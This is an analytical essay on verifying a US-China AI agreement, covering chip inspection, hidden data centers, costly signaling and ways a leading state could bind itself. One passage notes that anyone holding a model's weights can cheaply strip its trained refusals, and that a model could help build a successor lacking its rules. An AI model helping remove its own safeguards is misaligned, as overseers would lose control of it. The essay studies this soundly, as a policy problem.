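| What B wants to know | How it could find out | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips a declared site holds | Inspectors count them and install cameras | Only permission to enter |
| Where chips are, without a visit | Chips prove their location by how fast they answer distant servers | Chips need better protection against tampering |
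| Whether a site could join a large training run | Inspectors limit the flow of data between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing equipment, plus access |
| What a site has been computing | Inspectors rerun part of the declared work | A data center that both sides trust |

A government that wanted a deal next year would have to rely mostly on inspectors walking through data centers, because most other methods require years of research and development. States can make up for immature technology by giving inspectors access, but that access makes inspection burdensome for A. Better technology would reduce the burden. A secure processor attached to each chip could confirm how a site was using its chips without revealing the work, and Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

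B would also have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each side could build its own processor and attach both to the chip, which would lock if they disagreed. They would also test a random sample of finished devices. Testing one in a thousand gives a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but less than a 10% chance for a batch of 100. Secretly training a large model would take many compromised chips, whereas a thief might need only one to copy a finished model. The devices would therefore enforce a limit on training better than a ban on spreading models. A state could also use them to bind itself.

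*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on data centers within a few years with serious effort. Detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices face much greater political obstacles. The US and Chinese presidents' agreement on human involvement in major military operations therefore falls in an area where compliance is unusually hard to check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper with American and Chinese coauthors, concludes that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need further testing.

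Cruder measures might give governments more time. A forum post, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, suggests wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that they could answer users' questions but not easily train a new model. The post estimates that such measures might take a year to introduce and that developers would need at least another year to get around them, leaving governments two years to develop something better. The estimate assumes that AI does not greatly speed up the search for a workaround, an assumption that METR's findings at Anthropic make doubtful.

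Governments can prepare all this before they want a deal, as IFP recommends. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, its researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues also argue that the United States should extend its lead over China, partly for leverage in negotiations. A longer lead would raise Washington's share of any deal, but it could also increase the shift in power that Beijing fears.

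### Where detection breaks down

Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that the search for hidden sites will fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. The tracking of new chips and the monitoring of declared sites hold up better, because inspectors follow each chip individually.

The table below shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would take to reach two proposed limits on training, 10^24 FLOP from the draft treaty and 10^27 FLOP from two other proposals. Sizes are given as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The times assume that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly 40% of its rated peak.

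| Size of hidden site | What a satellite might see | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | A very large facility, difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 chips | Unusually large cooling equipment | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 chips | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 chips | A 12-meter container | 9.5 months | About 800 years |

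Satellites stop being useful for finding data centers somewhere below 10,000 chips. One automated search of satellite images found every data center in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four smaller ones. Nobody had tried to disguise these sites. *How to Catch a GPU* can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and estimates that about a million of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips might remain untraced even after a thorough search of the records.

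Whether this matters depends on the limit. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would take eight years to break the higher limit, so B could tolerate slow detection. The same site could break the lower limit in three days, before anyone could inspect it. A training run of 10^24 FLOP is small compared with those used for today's frontier models and would not by itself give A a decisive lead. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. A deal could become unenforceable without anyone breaking it, unless the parties kept lowering the limit or also restricted the research.

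Research is even harder to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher considers a cluster that small effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes enough compute to attract attention.

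Inspectors might do better to focus on people. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers could help advance the frontier, and most of the 28 methods in the paper depend on human sources or on access to the places where these people work. The methods include interviews, resident auditors and rewards for whistleblowers. One precedent is an American program for reporting financial fraud, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Such methods would become somewhat less effective if AI took over most of the research, because copies of a model are easier to hide than scientists, and rewards or asylum would give them no incentive to report violations.

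International inspectors would also need the right to enter sites that a government had not declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host may not refuse. No member has ever used this right, so there is no record of how a government would respond to such a demand from a rival.

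## What public positions and costly actions reveal

Inspectors can count a rival's chips, but a government has to infer from the rival's words and actions whether it intends to keep a promise or carry out a threat. Much of what the government hears is cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice and bind no one. Costly signals are actions that are informative because they require a sacrifice that some kinds of actor would not make.

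### When free statements carry information

Cheap talk can be informative if the two sides want roughly the same thing. In the standard model, by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, one player knows a fact and the other decides what to do after hearing from the first. Suppose A has learned how dangerous a new kind of AI is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and B must decide how cautious to be. B wants its caution to match the danger. A wants B to be more cautious than that by an amount b, perhaps because B's caution also slows down a competitor.

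If b is 0, A can tell the truth and B will believe it. If b is 0.05, A can't credibly report an exact figure, because B would expect it to add a little. Assuming B starts out thinking every level of danger equally likely, A can convey at most whether the danger is below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47. The top range is the widest because A is tempted to exaggerate, so its more alarming messages have to be vaguer. At b = 0.1 only two ranges remain, and from 0.25 upward B learns nothing from what A says. The Chinese officials who dismissed American warnings about runaway AI in 2024 may have assumed that b was large.

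Promises are harder to believe than warnings. In the sabotage game with a shared danger, a country that plans to sabotage its rival gets 2 if the rival holds back and −1 if the rival sabotages too. It therefore wants the rival to hold back, and will promise restraint whether or not it plans to keep the promise. Such promises may help two governments coordinate if they already trust each other, but they can't create that trust.

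A statement with no action behind it is more believable when it is about priorities. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, discusses a model in which two states bargain over two issues at once. A state that says it cares most about one issue gives up much of its chance of winning concessions on the other, which makes the statement believable. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more credible. If Beijing said that it cared more about chips than about who writes technical standards, Washington would have some reason to believe it.

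### Four kinds of cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to make a position believable. A leader can sink costs, by spending a lot of money now that they can't recover whatever happens next, or tie hands, by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through.

Suppose a government threatens to leave the talks unless it gets more chips. Being believed is worth 0.10 of the stake to a government that means it, but only 0.04 to a bluffing one, which cares less about chips. If making the threat requires a sacrifice of 0.05, a bluffer would lose by making it, but a determined government would still gain. Tying hands, or creating a penalty for backing down, can also deter bluffing, and a determined government loses nothing by it because it never backs down. If the rival tests the threat one time in four, a bluffer gains 0.04 in the other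 three cases, or 0.03 on average, so a penalty of more than 0.12 is enough. However, a leader for whom retreating would be too damaging may end up in a conflict that both sides wanted to avoid.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types differ both in when the signaler incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the signaler does later. Separating these differences gives four types. The AI examples are illustrations.

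| | Cost is the same whatever the signaler does later | Cost depends on whether the signaler follows through |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk cost: a company cancels a training run and deletes the half-finished model | Reducible cost: a government leaves a deposit with a neutral party and gets it back if it keeps the deal |
| **Paid later** | Installment cost: a government agrees to host permanent inspectors | Tied hands: a president publicly pledges to stay below a compute limit |

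Real signals often mix these types. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Quek puts the upkeep at about $260 million a year for a base in a NATO country. Permanent inspectors also impose installment costs, but the host can expel them, so a rival should discount the future installments.

Reducible costs also include preparations that would lessen the harm a state suffers if it carries out a threat. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Such preparations would have reduced the harm of a war to Americans, though they would hardly have helped the United States win it. According to Quek, the report was among the key intelligence that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, received just before he proposed a settlement.

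Quek tested the four types on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Each read about an imaginary country that threatened war over territory and had attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to the threat, where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out the threat. The table gives the average ratings.

| Type of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
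| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more believable only when the country could get the money back by following through. Small costs of the other types made no significant difference, which fits Fearon's suspicion that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. The rise from 4.00 to 4.35 for a large installment cost could also be due to chance. Comparisons between rows are less reliable, because the wording alone moved the ratings of a costless threat from 3.11 to 4.45.

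In the experiment, a country loses 10 if it backs down and nothing if it follows through, whether it pays a refundable deposit of 10 up front or faces a penalty of 10 later. With the deposit, the country has already handed over the 10, so its rival doesn't need to believe that anyone will collect a penalty. This could matter a good deal in AI negotiations, where one side may become too strong to punish. However, the respondents judged threats between imaginary countries, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how Beijing would interpret an American promise.

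### Whether leaders pay for breaking their word

The best-known way for leaders to tie their own hands is to take a position in public. Fearon argued in 1994 that a leader who threatens a rival and then backs down loses support at home. He called this loss an audience cost, and the term now also covers damage to a leader's standing abroad. A rival that knows backing down would hurt the leader should take a public threat more seriously than a private one.

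*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs, using experiments embedded in opinion surveys. Respondents judged either a leader who stayed out of a crisis or one who made a threat and then backed down. They disapproved more of the leader who backed down, under a wide range of conditions.

This shows that audience costs exist, but not that they are large enough to change what leaders do. Trager and Vavreck (2011) pointed out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare them with the political damage from going to war. Suppose that a president would lose 15 points of approval by backing down and 20 by fighting an unpopular war. The president would still lose less approval by backing down, and a rival who knew this would ignore the threat. Similarly, a president who promised to leave the AI talks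 unless China accepted inspections might lose more support from the trade disruption caused by leaving than from breaking the promise.

The surveys may also exaggerate the penalty leaders face for inconsistency. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) argues that respondents dislike politicians who are inconsistent on any subject, so their disapproval may have little to do with foreign policy or the country's reputation. *When Do Broken Campaign Promises Matter* (2025) reports four experiments with 7,030 people in two countries. Breaking a promise lowered a leader's rating on that issue but had little effect on their overall rating, and people made excuses for leaders on their own side.

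Historians and political scientists who looked for audience costs in real crises found very few. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined crises after 1945 and found hardly any evidence that the mechanism had operated. One reason they give is that leaders think it unwise to make threats that clearly commit them. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen great-power crises and could hardly identify one in which audience costs played much of a role.

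This evidence has its own bias, because a rival may concede before any crisis begins if a leader would clearly suffer badly for retreating, leaving historians no crisis to study. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) make this point in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*. They then test whether people in the threatened country realize that the other side's leader would suffer for backing down, which the theory had mostly taken for granted. In October 2025 they presented 1,404 American adults with a dispute over a US military base abroad. In some versions a foreign leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and in others the leader made no threat.

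Respondents expected the foreign public to punish the empty threat. The share who thought the leader's own people would approve was 28.6 percentage points lower than when there was no threat. The drop was 27.1 points for a democracy and 30.0 for a dictatorship, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The threats also made an attack seem more likely, by 21.8 points for a democracy and 23.7 for a dictatorship. A Chinese leader's public position might therefore carry as much weight with Americans as an American leader's would with the Chinese. Leaders may differ from survey respondents, however. According to Takei and colleagues' account of the historical research, Khrushchev paid little attention to the domestic pressure on President Kennedy in 1962, although Kennedy had announced his position on television.

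The evidence above concerns threats, but an AI agreement depends mostly on promises. Takei also ran an experiment on broken assurances. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about an imagined military buildup by China or Japan, and half also read that the buildup broke an earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. This information lowered the share who would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the drop was only 5 points and not statistically significant. On a four-point credibility scale, the declines were 0.40 for China and 0.16 for Japan.

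Since both groups read about the same buildup, the difference came from the broken promise. But learning of it did not significantly reduce respondents' willingness to work with either government, and only three of eight comparisons using other measures of reputation showed a clear loss. If Washington broke a promise to Beijing about AI, its allies might not mind very much, and the Chinese public, who might mind a great deal, would have no way to punish an American president.

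### Resolve and reassurance

A government negotiating over AI usually sends its rival two signals. It signals resolve ("We will not slow down") to win concessions, and reassurance ("We will not use this against you") to keep the rival from acting while it still can. Yoder argues that reassurance is generally harder, for reasons that apply closely to AI.

The coming shift in power makes A's threats more credible and its promises less so. If A threatens to walk out today, B can expect it to be even more willing to do so when it is stronger. But while A is relatively weak, it has good reason to cooperate whatever it intends, because showing hostility would invite B to stop its rise, so B can't easily tell whether A's cooperation is sincere. American observers had this difficulty with China in the early 2000s, when Beijing cooperated with American-led institutions and some pointed out that even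 a hostile China would have done so.

The two kinds of signal also differ in how they affect an honest government. If A means to keep racing, new data centers are useful to it apart from the signal they send. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, makes a comparable point about mobilizing troops, which costs money whatever happens but also improves the odds in a war. A cap on computing power, by contrast, leaves even an honest A more exposed to B and to other countries. An honest A may therefore offer only a small gesture, which a dishonest one can easily copy.

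Domestic audiences also add less credibility to assurances than to threats. Voters who distrust a rival are unlikely to punish a leader for withdrawing a concession to it. Yoder reports that in experiments, audience costs were either weaker for assurances than for threats or absent. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that American voters would punish a broken promise to an adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the United States.

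Showing resolve and offering reassurance can undermine each other. The data centers that convince B that A will not back down also increase the power that B fears. In the earlier example, the states are very patient and fighting destroys 10% of the stake. A buildout that B expects to raise A's chance of prevailing by 10 points then gets A better terms, but one that B expects to raise it by 12 points prevents a deal. If A instead slows its buildout to reassure B, B may conclude that A is desperate for an agreement and ask for more.

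A's demands, like B's threat of sabotage, work only alongside some assurance. A has to look determined enough for B to take its demands seriously, but not so ambitious that B sees no point in giving in. An offer such as "We will slow down if you do, and you can check" comes closer to this than an unconditional refusal or an unconditional pause.

A could also be firm on one issue and reassuring on another, but B may not be able to tell which issue motivates A's behavior. Yoder lists four possible motives for China's push into the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping and national identity. The United States would worry much less about natural resources and national identity, so China has a reason to emphasize those. The motive for building data centers, which serve civilian and military AI alike, is at least as ambiguous.

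Yoder suggests that a declining state can make its rival's cooperation more informative by imposing limited containment no matter how the rival behaves. If B keeps some chip controls regardless, a hostile A gains less by pretending to be friendly. But the same controls also hurt an honest A, which may take them as proof that B will never be satisfied.

### One sentence, several audiences

Governments and companies rarely get to address a rival alone. The table shows how four audiences might understand the two messages.

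| Audience | "We will not slow down" | "We will not use this against you" |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Confidence, or disregard for safety | Prudence, or a concession to an adversary |
| Investors | Continued spending and growth | Possible limits on sales to the military |
| Allies | Protection, or the risk of a crisis | Doubt about whether the promise leaves them exposed |
| The rival | Resolve, and a growing threat | A promise that is free to make |

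A leader who adjusts a message for one audience also changes what the others hear. If an American president describes a pause as a victory over China to satisfy voters, Beijing will suspect a trick. But a mixed audience can also make a speaker more honest. Exaggerating its models' power may please a company's investors but also invite regulation, so the company has some reason to be accurate in public. This only works if the pressures from the two audiences are fairly equal, and a company that needs a lot of money will probably worry about its investors first.

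In *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner made an early attempt to apply this theory to AI policy. They found that signals from governments and companies can reinforce or contradict each other, and that commitments are more credible when leaders in both sectors give compatible messages. They also warned that officials may misinterpret a signal if they don't know enough about the technology. Openness can make a signal clearer but conflicts with privacy and security. They recommended that governments rehearse costly signals in tabletop exercises and discuss them with rivals as well as allies.

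Imbrie and colleagues give the example of Anthropic holding back its Claude model until another company had released a similar one. They classed the delay as an installment cost and took it as evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid the rush that ChatGPT had seemed to set off. Their favorable reading is more notable because Toner, one of the coauthors, was then on the board of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. But the delay is weak evidence about the future, because Anthropic was then a young company and is now one of the leaders, with much more to lose by waiting. Patell and Guest apply the same four types of cost to states and find a similar difficulty on a larger scale, since sums that look enormous today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer.

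CSET also noted that companies' motives may diverge from those of their home state, but a rival may not make that distinction. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The writers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power, although DeepMind was a London laboratory owned by an American company. The inference has some basis. The US government has since awarded AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and might work more closely with such companies.

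The mistake could prevent a deal. Suppose an American executive tells investors that superintelligence is two years away, and B takes this to mean that A's chance of prevailing will soon rise from 0.4 to 0.8. In the earlier example of a secret program, B did better to fight once it put the probability of such a rise above one-sixth. B could therefore choose to fight even if it was fairly sure that the executive's claim was false. Washington could deny that the company spoke for it, but the denial would be cheap talk too.

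### How to read a public position

An observer can start by asking who would face a penalty if the speaker abandoned the position, and when. A penalty that falls after the speaker has become dominant, or on a successor, adds little credibility to the position today. The observer can then ask whether an insincere speaker would have said or done the same.

| Public position | Who would pay for abandoning it, and when | Would an insincere speaker do the same? |
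|---|---|---|
| An executive predicts superintelligence within two years | The company, modestly, once the date has passed | Probably, because the claim helps to raise money now |
| A president pledges never to use AI to threaten a rival's survival | A later president, after the country has become stronger, or nobody | Yes, because the pledge discourages the rival from acting early |
| A government says it will not slow down and pays for new data centers | Taxpayers have already paid, and abandoning the plan would waste part of the money | Less often, although the centers may also be profitable |
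| A government leaves a large deposit that it forfeits if it breaks a compute limit | The government, which has already paid | Only if cheating is worth more than the deposit or seems unlikely to be caught |

The answer to the last question also determines how far an observer should change its mind. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A sincerely wants a limit on training. If a sincere A would make a public pledge with 90% probability and an insincere A with 80%, the pledge raises B's estimate only to about 33%. If A instead takes a costly step that a sincere government would take with 60% probability and an insincere one with 10%, the estimate rises to 72%.

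Refusing to make an easy statement can be more informative than making it. With the same figures, if A declines the pledge, B's estimate falls from 30% to about 18%, because a sincere government would have little reason to refuse.

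## How a leading state could bind itself not to exploit its lead

If A could convince B that it will never threaten B's survival, B would have less reason to attack while it still can. But A has to make this promise believable before it gains the power to break it. Patell and Guest built a small game to find out when such a promise can work, and then looked for ways the United States could make one. They start with the hardest case, in which both sides know that A will gain a decisive strategic advantage.

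One argument for restraint is that it would serve the United States' own interests, because a preventive war would be very costly even if the country won. During the Cold War, Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability at the expense of being able to win.

### How large a penalty has to be

A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A would gain V_D by overrunning B if it is aggressive, and nothing if it is restrained. A moves first and sends a signal, m. In the first version of the game, m is a penalty that A arranges to suffer if it later exploits its advantage. B sees the signal and either attacks or waits. If B attacks, each side loses c. If B waits, A gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. B loses V_B if A does so.

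The table shows the payoffs when c is 10, V_D is 50 and V_B is 100. A payoff of zero means peace in which A does not use its advantage.

| What happens | Restrained A | Aggressive A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| B waits, A exploits its advantage | −m | 50 − m | −100 |
| B waits, A holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a signal, B attacks if it thinks A is more than 10% likely to be aggressive, because it would then lose more than 10 on average by waiting.

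A signal could change this in two ways. In a separating equilibrium, only a restrained A sends the signal, so B learns which kind of A it faces. In a pooling equilibrium, both kinds send it, so B learns nothing about A's intentions, but B can still wait safely if the penalty is large enough to deter even an aggressive A.

Pooling works only if the penalty is at least V_D, which is 50 here. A penalty of 50 leaves an aggressive A with nothing to gain by exploiting its lead. If the penalty is 49, A still comes out ahead by 1, so it will accept the penalty, wait for its advantage and then overrun B. In this version of the game, a penalty even slightly below V_D therefore leaves B no better off than having no penalty.

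The promise doesn't reveal whether A is aggressive, because an aggressive A can make it too. The penalty applies only if A breaks the promise, and making the promise saves A from an attack. Patell and Guest find one exception, which arises when an aggressive A fears that B will build its own powerful AI if A leaves its advantage unused. If that would be worse for A than being attacked now, and the penalty is at least V_D + c (60 here), an aggressive A will refuse to make the promise.

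If this succeeded, B would learn that A is aggressive and then go to war. Pooling keeps the peace with both kinds of A. A penalty that restrains any government is therefore more useful for avoiding war than a test of what the present one intends. The same fear raises the penalty needed even for pooling. If an aggressive A would lose 5 by holding back, the penalty has to be at least 55.

### Why an expensive gesture does not help

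Of the four kinds of costly signal, sunk costs and installment costs fall on A however it behaves later. Patell and Guest prove that neither can separate a restrained A from an aggressive one. A restrained A gains only the avoidance of war from B's trust, so it will accept a loss of at most 10 to earn it. An aggressive A avoids the war and can also exploit its lead, so it would accept a loss of up to 60. Any loss large enough to deter the aggressive A would therefore already have deterred the restrained one.

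An insincere government gains more than a sincere one from having its promise of restraint believed, whereas with threats the sincere government usually gains more.

The proof assumes that the signal lowers A's payoff by the same amount whether A is restrained or aggressive. A step that lowered a restrained A's payoff by less than 10 and an aggressive A's by more than 60 would still separate the two types. Scrapping weapons that are useful only for conquest might not qualify, because an aggressive A that expected its AI to design better ones would lose little by giving them up.

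The remaining options are penalties that depend on what A does later. The most familiar is damage to its reputation, which Patell and Guest think would matter somewhat but be too small by itself to bind A. A country would keep its rivals' goodwill if it used its AI only to outgrow them, but would lose it if it ruled them by force.

### When the leaders change

A restrained government may also be followed by an aggressive one, or become aggressive itself as dominance comes within reach. Let q be the chance of this happening before A gains its advantage. If the signal tells B only about the present government, waiting costs B an average of qV_B, so B waits only if

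q ≤ c/V_B.

With the numbers above, B will tolerate at most a 10% chance of aggression. If the chance of a turn to aggression is 2% a year, B can rely on a promise that has to last five years but not six. Any doubt about the present leaders also counts toward the 10%. The limit is higher if attacking is more dangerous for B. If B would lose 50 by attacking, as it easily might against a nuclear power, it would tolerate an even chance of aggression.

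Patell and Guest use this to argue that a change of leader can break the pooling equilibrium, but by their own payoffs it should survive. Pooling requires a penalty of at least V_D, which is enough to stop even an aggressive president from gaining by attacking, whether incumbent or successor. B therefore doesn't need to know who will be president.

The problem does arise in two other situations. The first is when a signal gives B information but imposes no penalty. Appointing generals who have a record of caution, for example, tells B little about the generals who will replace them. The second is when dominance becomes worth more than the penalty. A penalty of 60 is enough when dominance is worth 50, but if AI progress raises that value to 80, B again depends on the character of whoever is in office. A successor might also dismantle the penalty before using the advantage, a move the game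 leaves out. So how hard a device is to remove matters as well as the size of its penalty.

### Rules built into models and chips

A model specification is a document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. American developers could add a rule to their specifications that models must respect other countries' sovereignty, and train their models to follow it. A model that followed the rule would refuse to help overrun another country. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China.

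Training does not make models obey reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that define it, can remove its refusals cheaply. B would need to know that nobody had altered the models it had inspected and that no secret ones existed. Patell and Guest suggest that the government audit any removal of the rule, limit who can use the altered versions and make changes to the specification in public. They expect these measures to make cheating only slightly slower and more embarrassing.

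Even a model that kept the rule could help with research that later produced a decisive weapon, and preventing this would mean blocking much useful science. The model could also help build a successor without the rule, unless it refused to work on one. Developers rely on being able to correct a model's goals when they turn out to be wrong, but a rule passed on this way would be very hard to change, and the same technique could preserve a bad principle indefinitely.

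Chips could instead enforce some limits, using the kind of secure processor that inspectors might one day rely on. The technology may need several more years of development, and it has the same trouble with general research. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could easily detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying packages or bombs. They also ask how to stop an army from swapping in an unrestricted chip when a war begins.

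A leading state, A, could offer a rival, B, one of two kinds of guarantee. A sovereignty guarantee lets A keep its lead but not use it to threaten B's security. A balance-of-power guarantee keeps the lead from growing, for example by capping the computing power used in training or by requiring A to share its best models. In one version of the second kind, each side could switch off much of the other's AI computing by withholding an operating license. B would then not need to trust A's intentions, but A would have to trust B not to use the switch for blackmail.

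Aarne and Petrie expect a leading state to much prefer the sovereignty guarantee. A lagging state may push early for the balance of power, because it could have little leverage left by the time new and unforeseen weapons appear. Restraint as Patell and Guest define it is a sovereignty guarantee. It would protect the lagging state from being overrun, but that state would still have to accept whatever terms a much stronger leading state offered on trade, technology and rules. In Fearon's model, the prospect of having to accept such terms is enough to cause a war.

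### Legislative checks on a first strike

A law could make an attack politically harder. Under the War Powers Resolution, an American president who uses force without congressional approval must report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days. Patell and Guest propose also requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, meaning an attack intended to prevent or severely limit retaliation. They would tighten the rules on covert action too, because a president can currently notify only a few congressional leaders and delay telling the rest.

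A law restricting a leading state's use of force would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and were expected to last more than a week. An attack carried out by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end within hours, so similar wording might not cover it.

Five days after the date on their paper, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which tested the existing checks. On April 30, at the 60-day deadline, the Senate voted 50 to 47 against stopping the war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Rejects War Powers Bid as Iran Conflict Hits 60 Days* (2026). President Trump then declared the military action "terminated" because of a ceasefire, although PolitiFact notes that hostilities continued periodically.

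In June both chambers passed a resolution directing President Trump to halt the Iran war, the Senate by 50 to 48. The White House said the vote had no significance (Prothom Alo, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump*), and Jewish Insider expected it to have little legal effect (*Senate approves House-passed Iran war powers resolution in largely symbolic move*, 2026). On July 23 the House again voted to require congressional approval, but within hours the Senate blocked a similar measure (Zengerle, *US House votes to curb Trump's Iran war powers but Senate backs president*, 2026). Gregory Meeks, a senior House Democrat, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) of plans for a resolution to sue the administration for ignoring Congress.

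A government in Beijing would have seen Congress object to the Iran war almost four months after it began and fail to end it. A decisive first strike would be over long before that. A president who disregards a deadline that falls after a war begins may also disregard a duty to consult Congress beforehand, though the Iran votes did not test such a duty. The war was also unpopular, but a quick and bloodless victory over a rival might be popular, giving lawmakers less reason to punish it. The penalty from such a law is probably well below V_D.

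### Chips held abroad as a deposit

With a deposit, A would hand something valuable to a third party and forfeit it by breaking its promise. This doesn't depend on voters. In the game, a deposit, like a penalty, works only if it is worth at least V_D.

If A gets the deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest therefore favor computer chips as the deposit. The United States could keep a large number of them in a country it doesn't control and go on using them remotely, so the deposit could stay there indefinitely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Chips also have an advantage over money, because the United States would lose part of the computing power behind its lead just as it tried to exploit that lead.

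The size of the deposit is hard to set because it has to keep pace with A's growing wealth. The deposit could grow with the American economy, or consist of things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts, though a government would probably value dominance over its rivals more than any artifacts.

A might also take the chips back by force. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on B, so that A would have to strike B and the host at once. But the host would need to be independent of Washington, willing to defy it in a crisis, and trustworthy enough to hold a large part of American computing power. Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today, and they aren't sure that it should.

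### Weapons that can only defend

An "active shield", an idea that goes back to a 1986 book by the engineer Eric Drexler, is a weapon that cannot fire until an enemy attacks. If most of the leading state's arsenal worked like this, it could not carry out a first strike. The locks that prevent unauthorized firing of nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, but they constrain individual officers and leave the government free to fire.

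B would have to be sure that the constraint was real, that A couldn't remove it and that A had few other weapons. The shield would also have to detect attacks reliably, even though A would gain by making it register a false attack and B by hiding a real one. Each side would argue for criteria it privately knew how to fool. A geographical limit is simpler, because the weapon only has to determine its own location. Patell and Guest give the example of a missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace.

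A more basic problem is that defense can threaten a rival. Fearon considers two routes to a decisive advantage, one of which is a nearly perfect missile defense, and Aarne and Petrie list advanced missile defense among the technologies that would undermine a rival's deterrent. Even if A obeyed every rule of an active shield, it could stop all of B's missiles and still threaten B with its old nuclear weapons, so a shield would reassure B only if it left B able to retaliate.

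### Automatic penalties

The leading state could also arrange for its own assets to shut down if it attacked. In one version, evidence of an American first strike would cut the power to important military data centers. This resembles a deposit held by a machine. The UN sanctions on Iran, which could return without a new vote, are a loose precedent.

In deterrence theory, the more automatic a response is, the less reason an enemy has to test it, a point War on the Rocks quotes from the economist Thomas Schelling. The Soviet Union applied this idea in its "Dead Hand" system, intended to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders could no longer order one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses that system as a warning, since there would have been little chance to stop it once something set it off. It also cites an American missile defense system that shot down a British plane in 2003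 after its operators, who had a minute to override it, trusted the system.

A false alarm would penalize A even though it had done nothing wrong. Suppose the penalty is 60 and there is a 1% chance each year that the system triggers by mistake. Over 20 years A can expect to lose about 11, which is more than the damage it would have suffered in the war it hoped to avoid. B would also have a motive to fake the evidence, because it would gain if A's data centers were crippled. A human override would solve this but would let A's leaders escape the penalty. A could also build new systems without the trigger, although this would take time and B might notice.

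### When partial assurance is enough

None of these devices clearly imposes a penalty of V_D or makes exploitation impossible. Patell and Guest hope that several together might be enough, but that is less likely because a government able to hide its best systems from inspectors could evade nearly all of them at once.

Their better argument is that the game assumes too much about what B believes. B may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that Washington would want to use it to destroy B. B may also expect any American lead to be temporary, in which case American restraint has to last only until B catches up. Mazarr writes that most reports on Chinese official thinking find no expectation of sudden strategic defeat, which supports this argument for now.

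Suppose B gives each of the three things it doubts a 50% chance. The chance that all three are true is then 12.5%, slightly above the 10% at which B attacks. Now suppose A accepts a penalty of 40, and B considers any value that A might place on dominance (V_D) from 0 to 100 equally likely. The penalty restrains an aggressive A in 40% of cases, which lowers the danger to 7.5%, so B waits. The same penalty did not stop B from attacking when B knew that V_D was 50.

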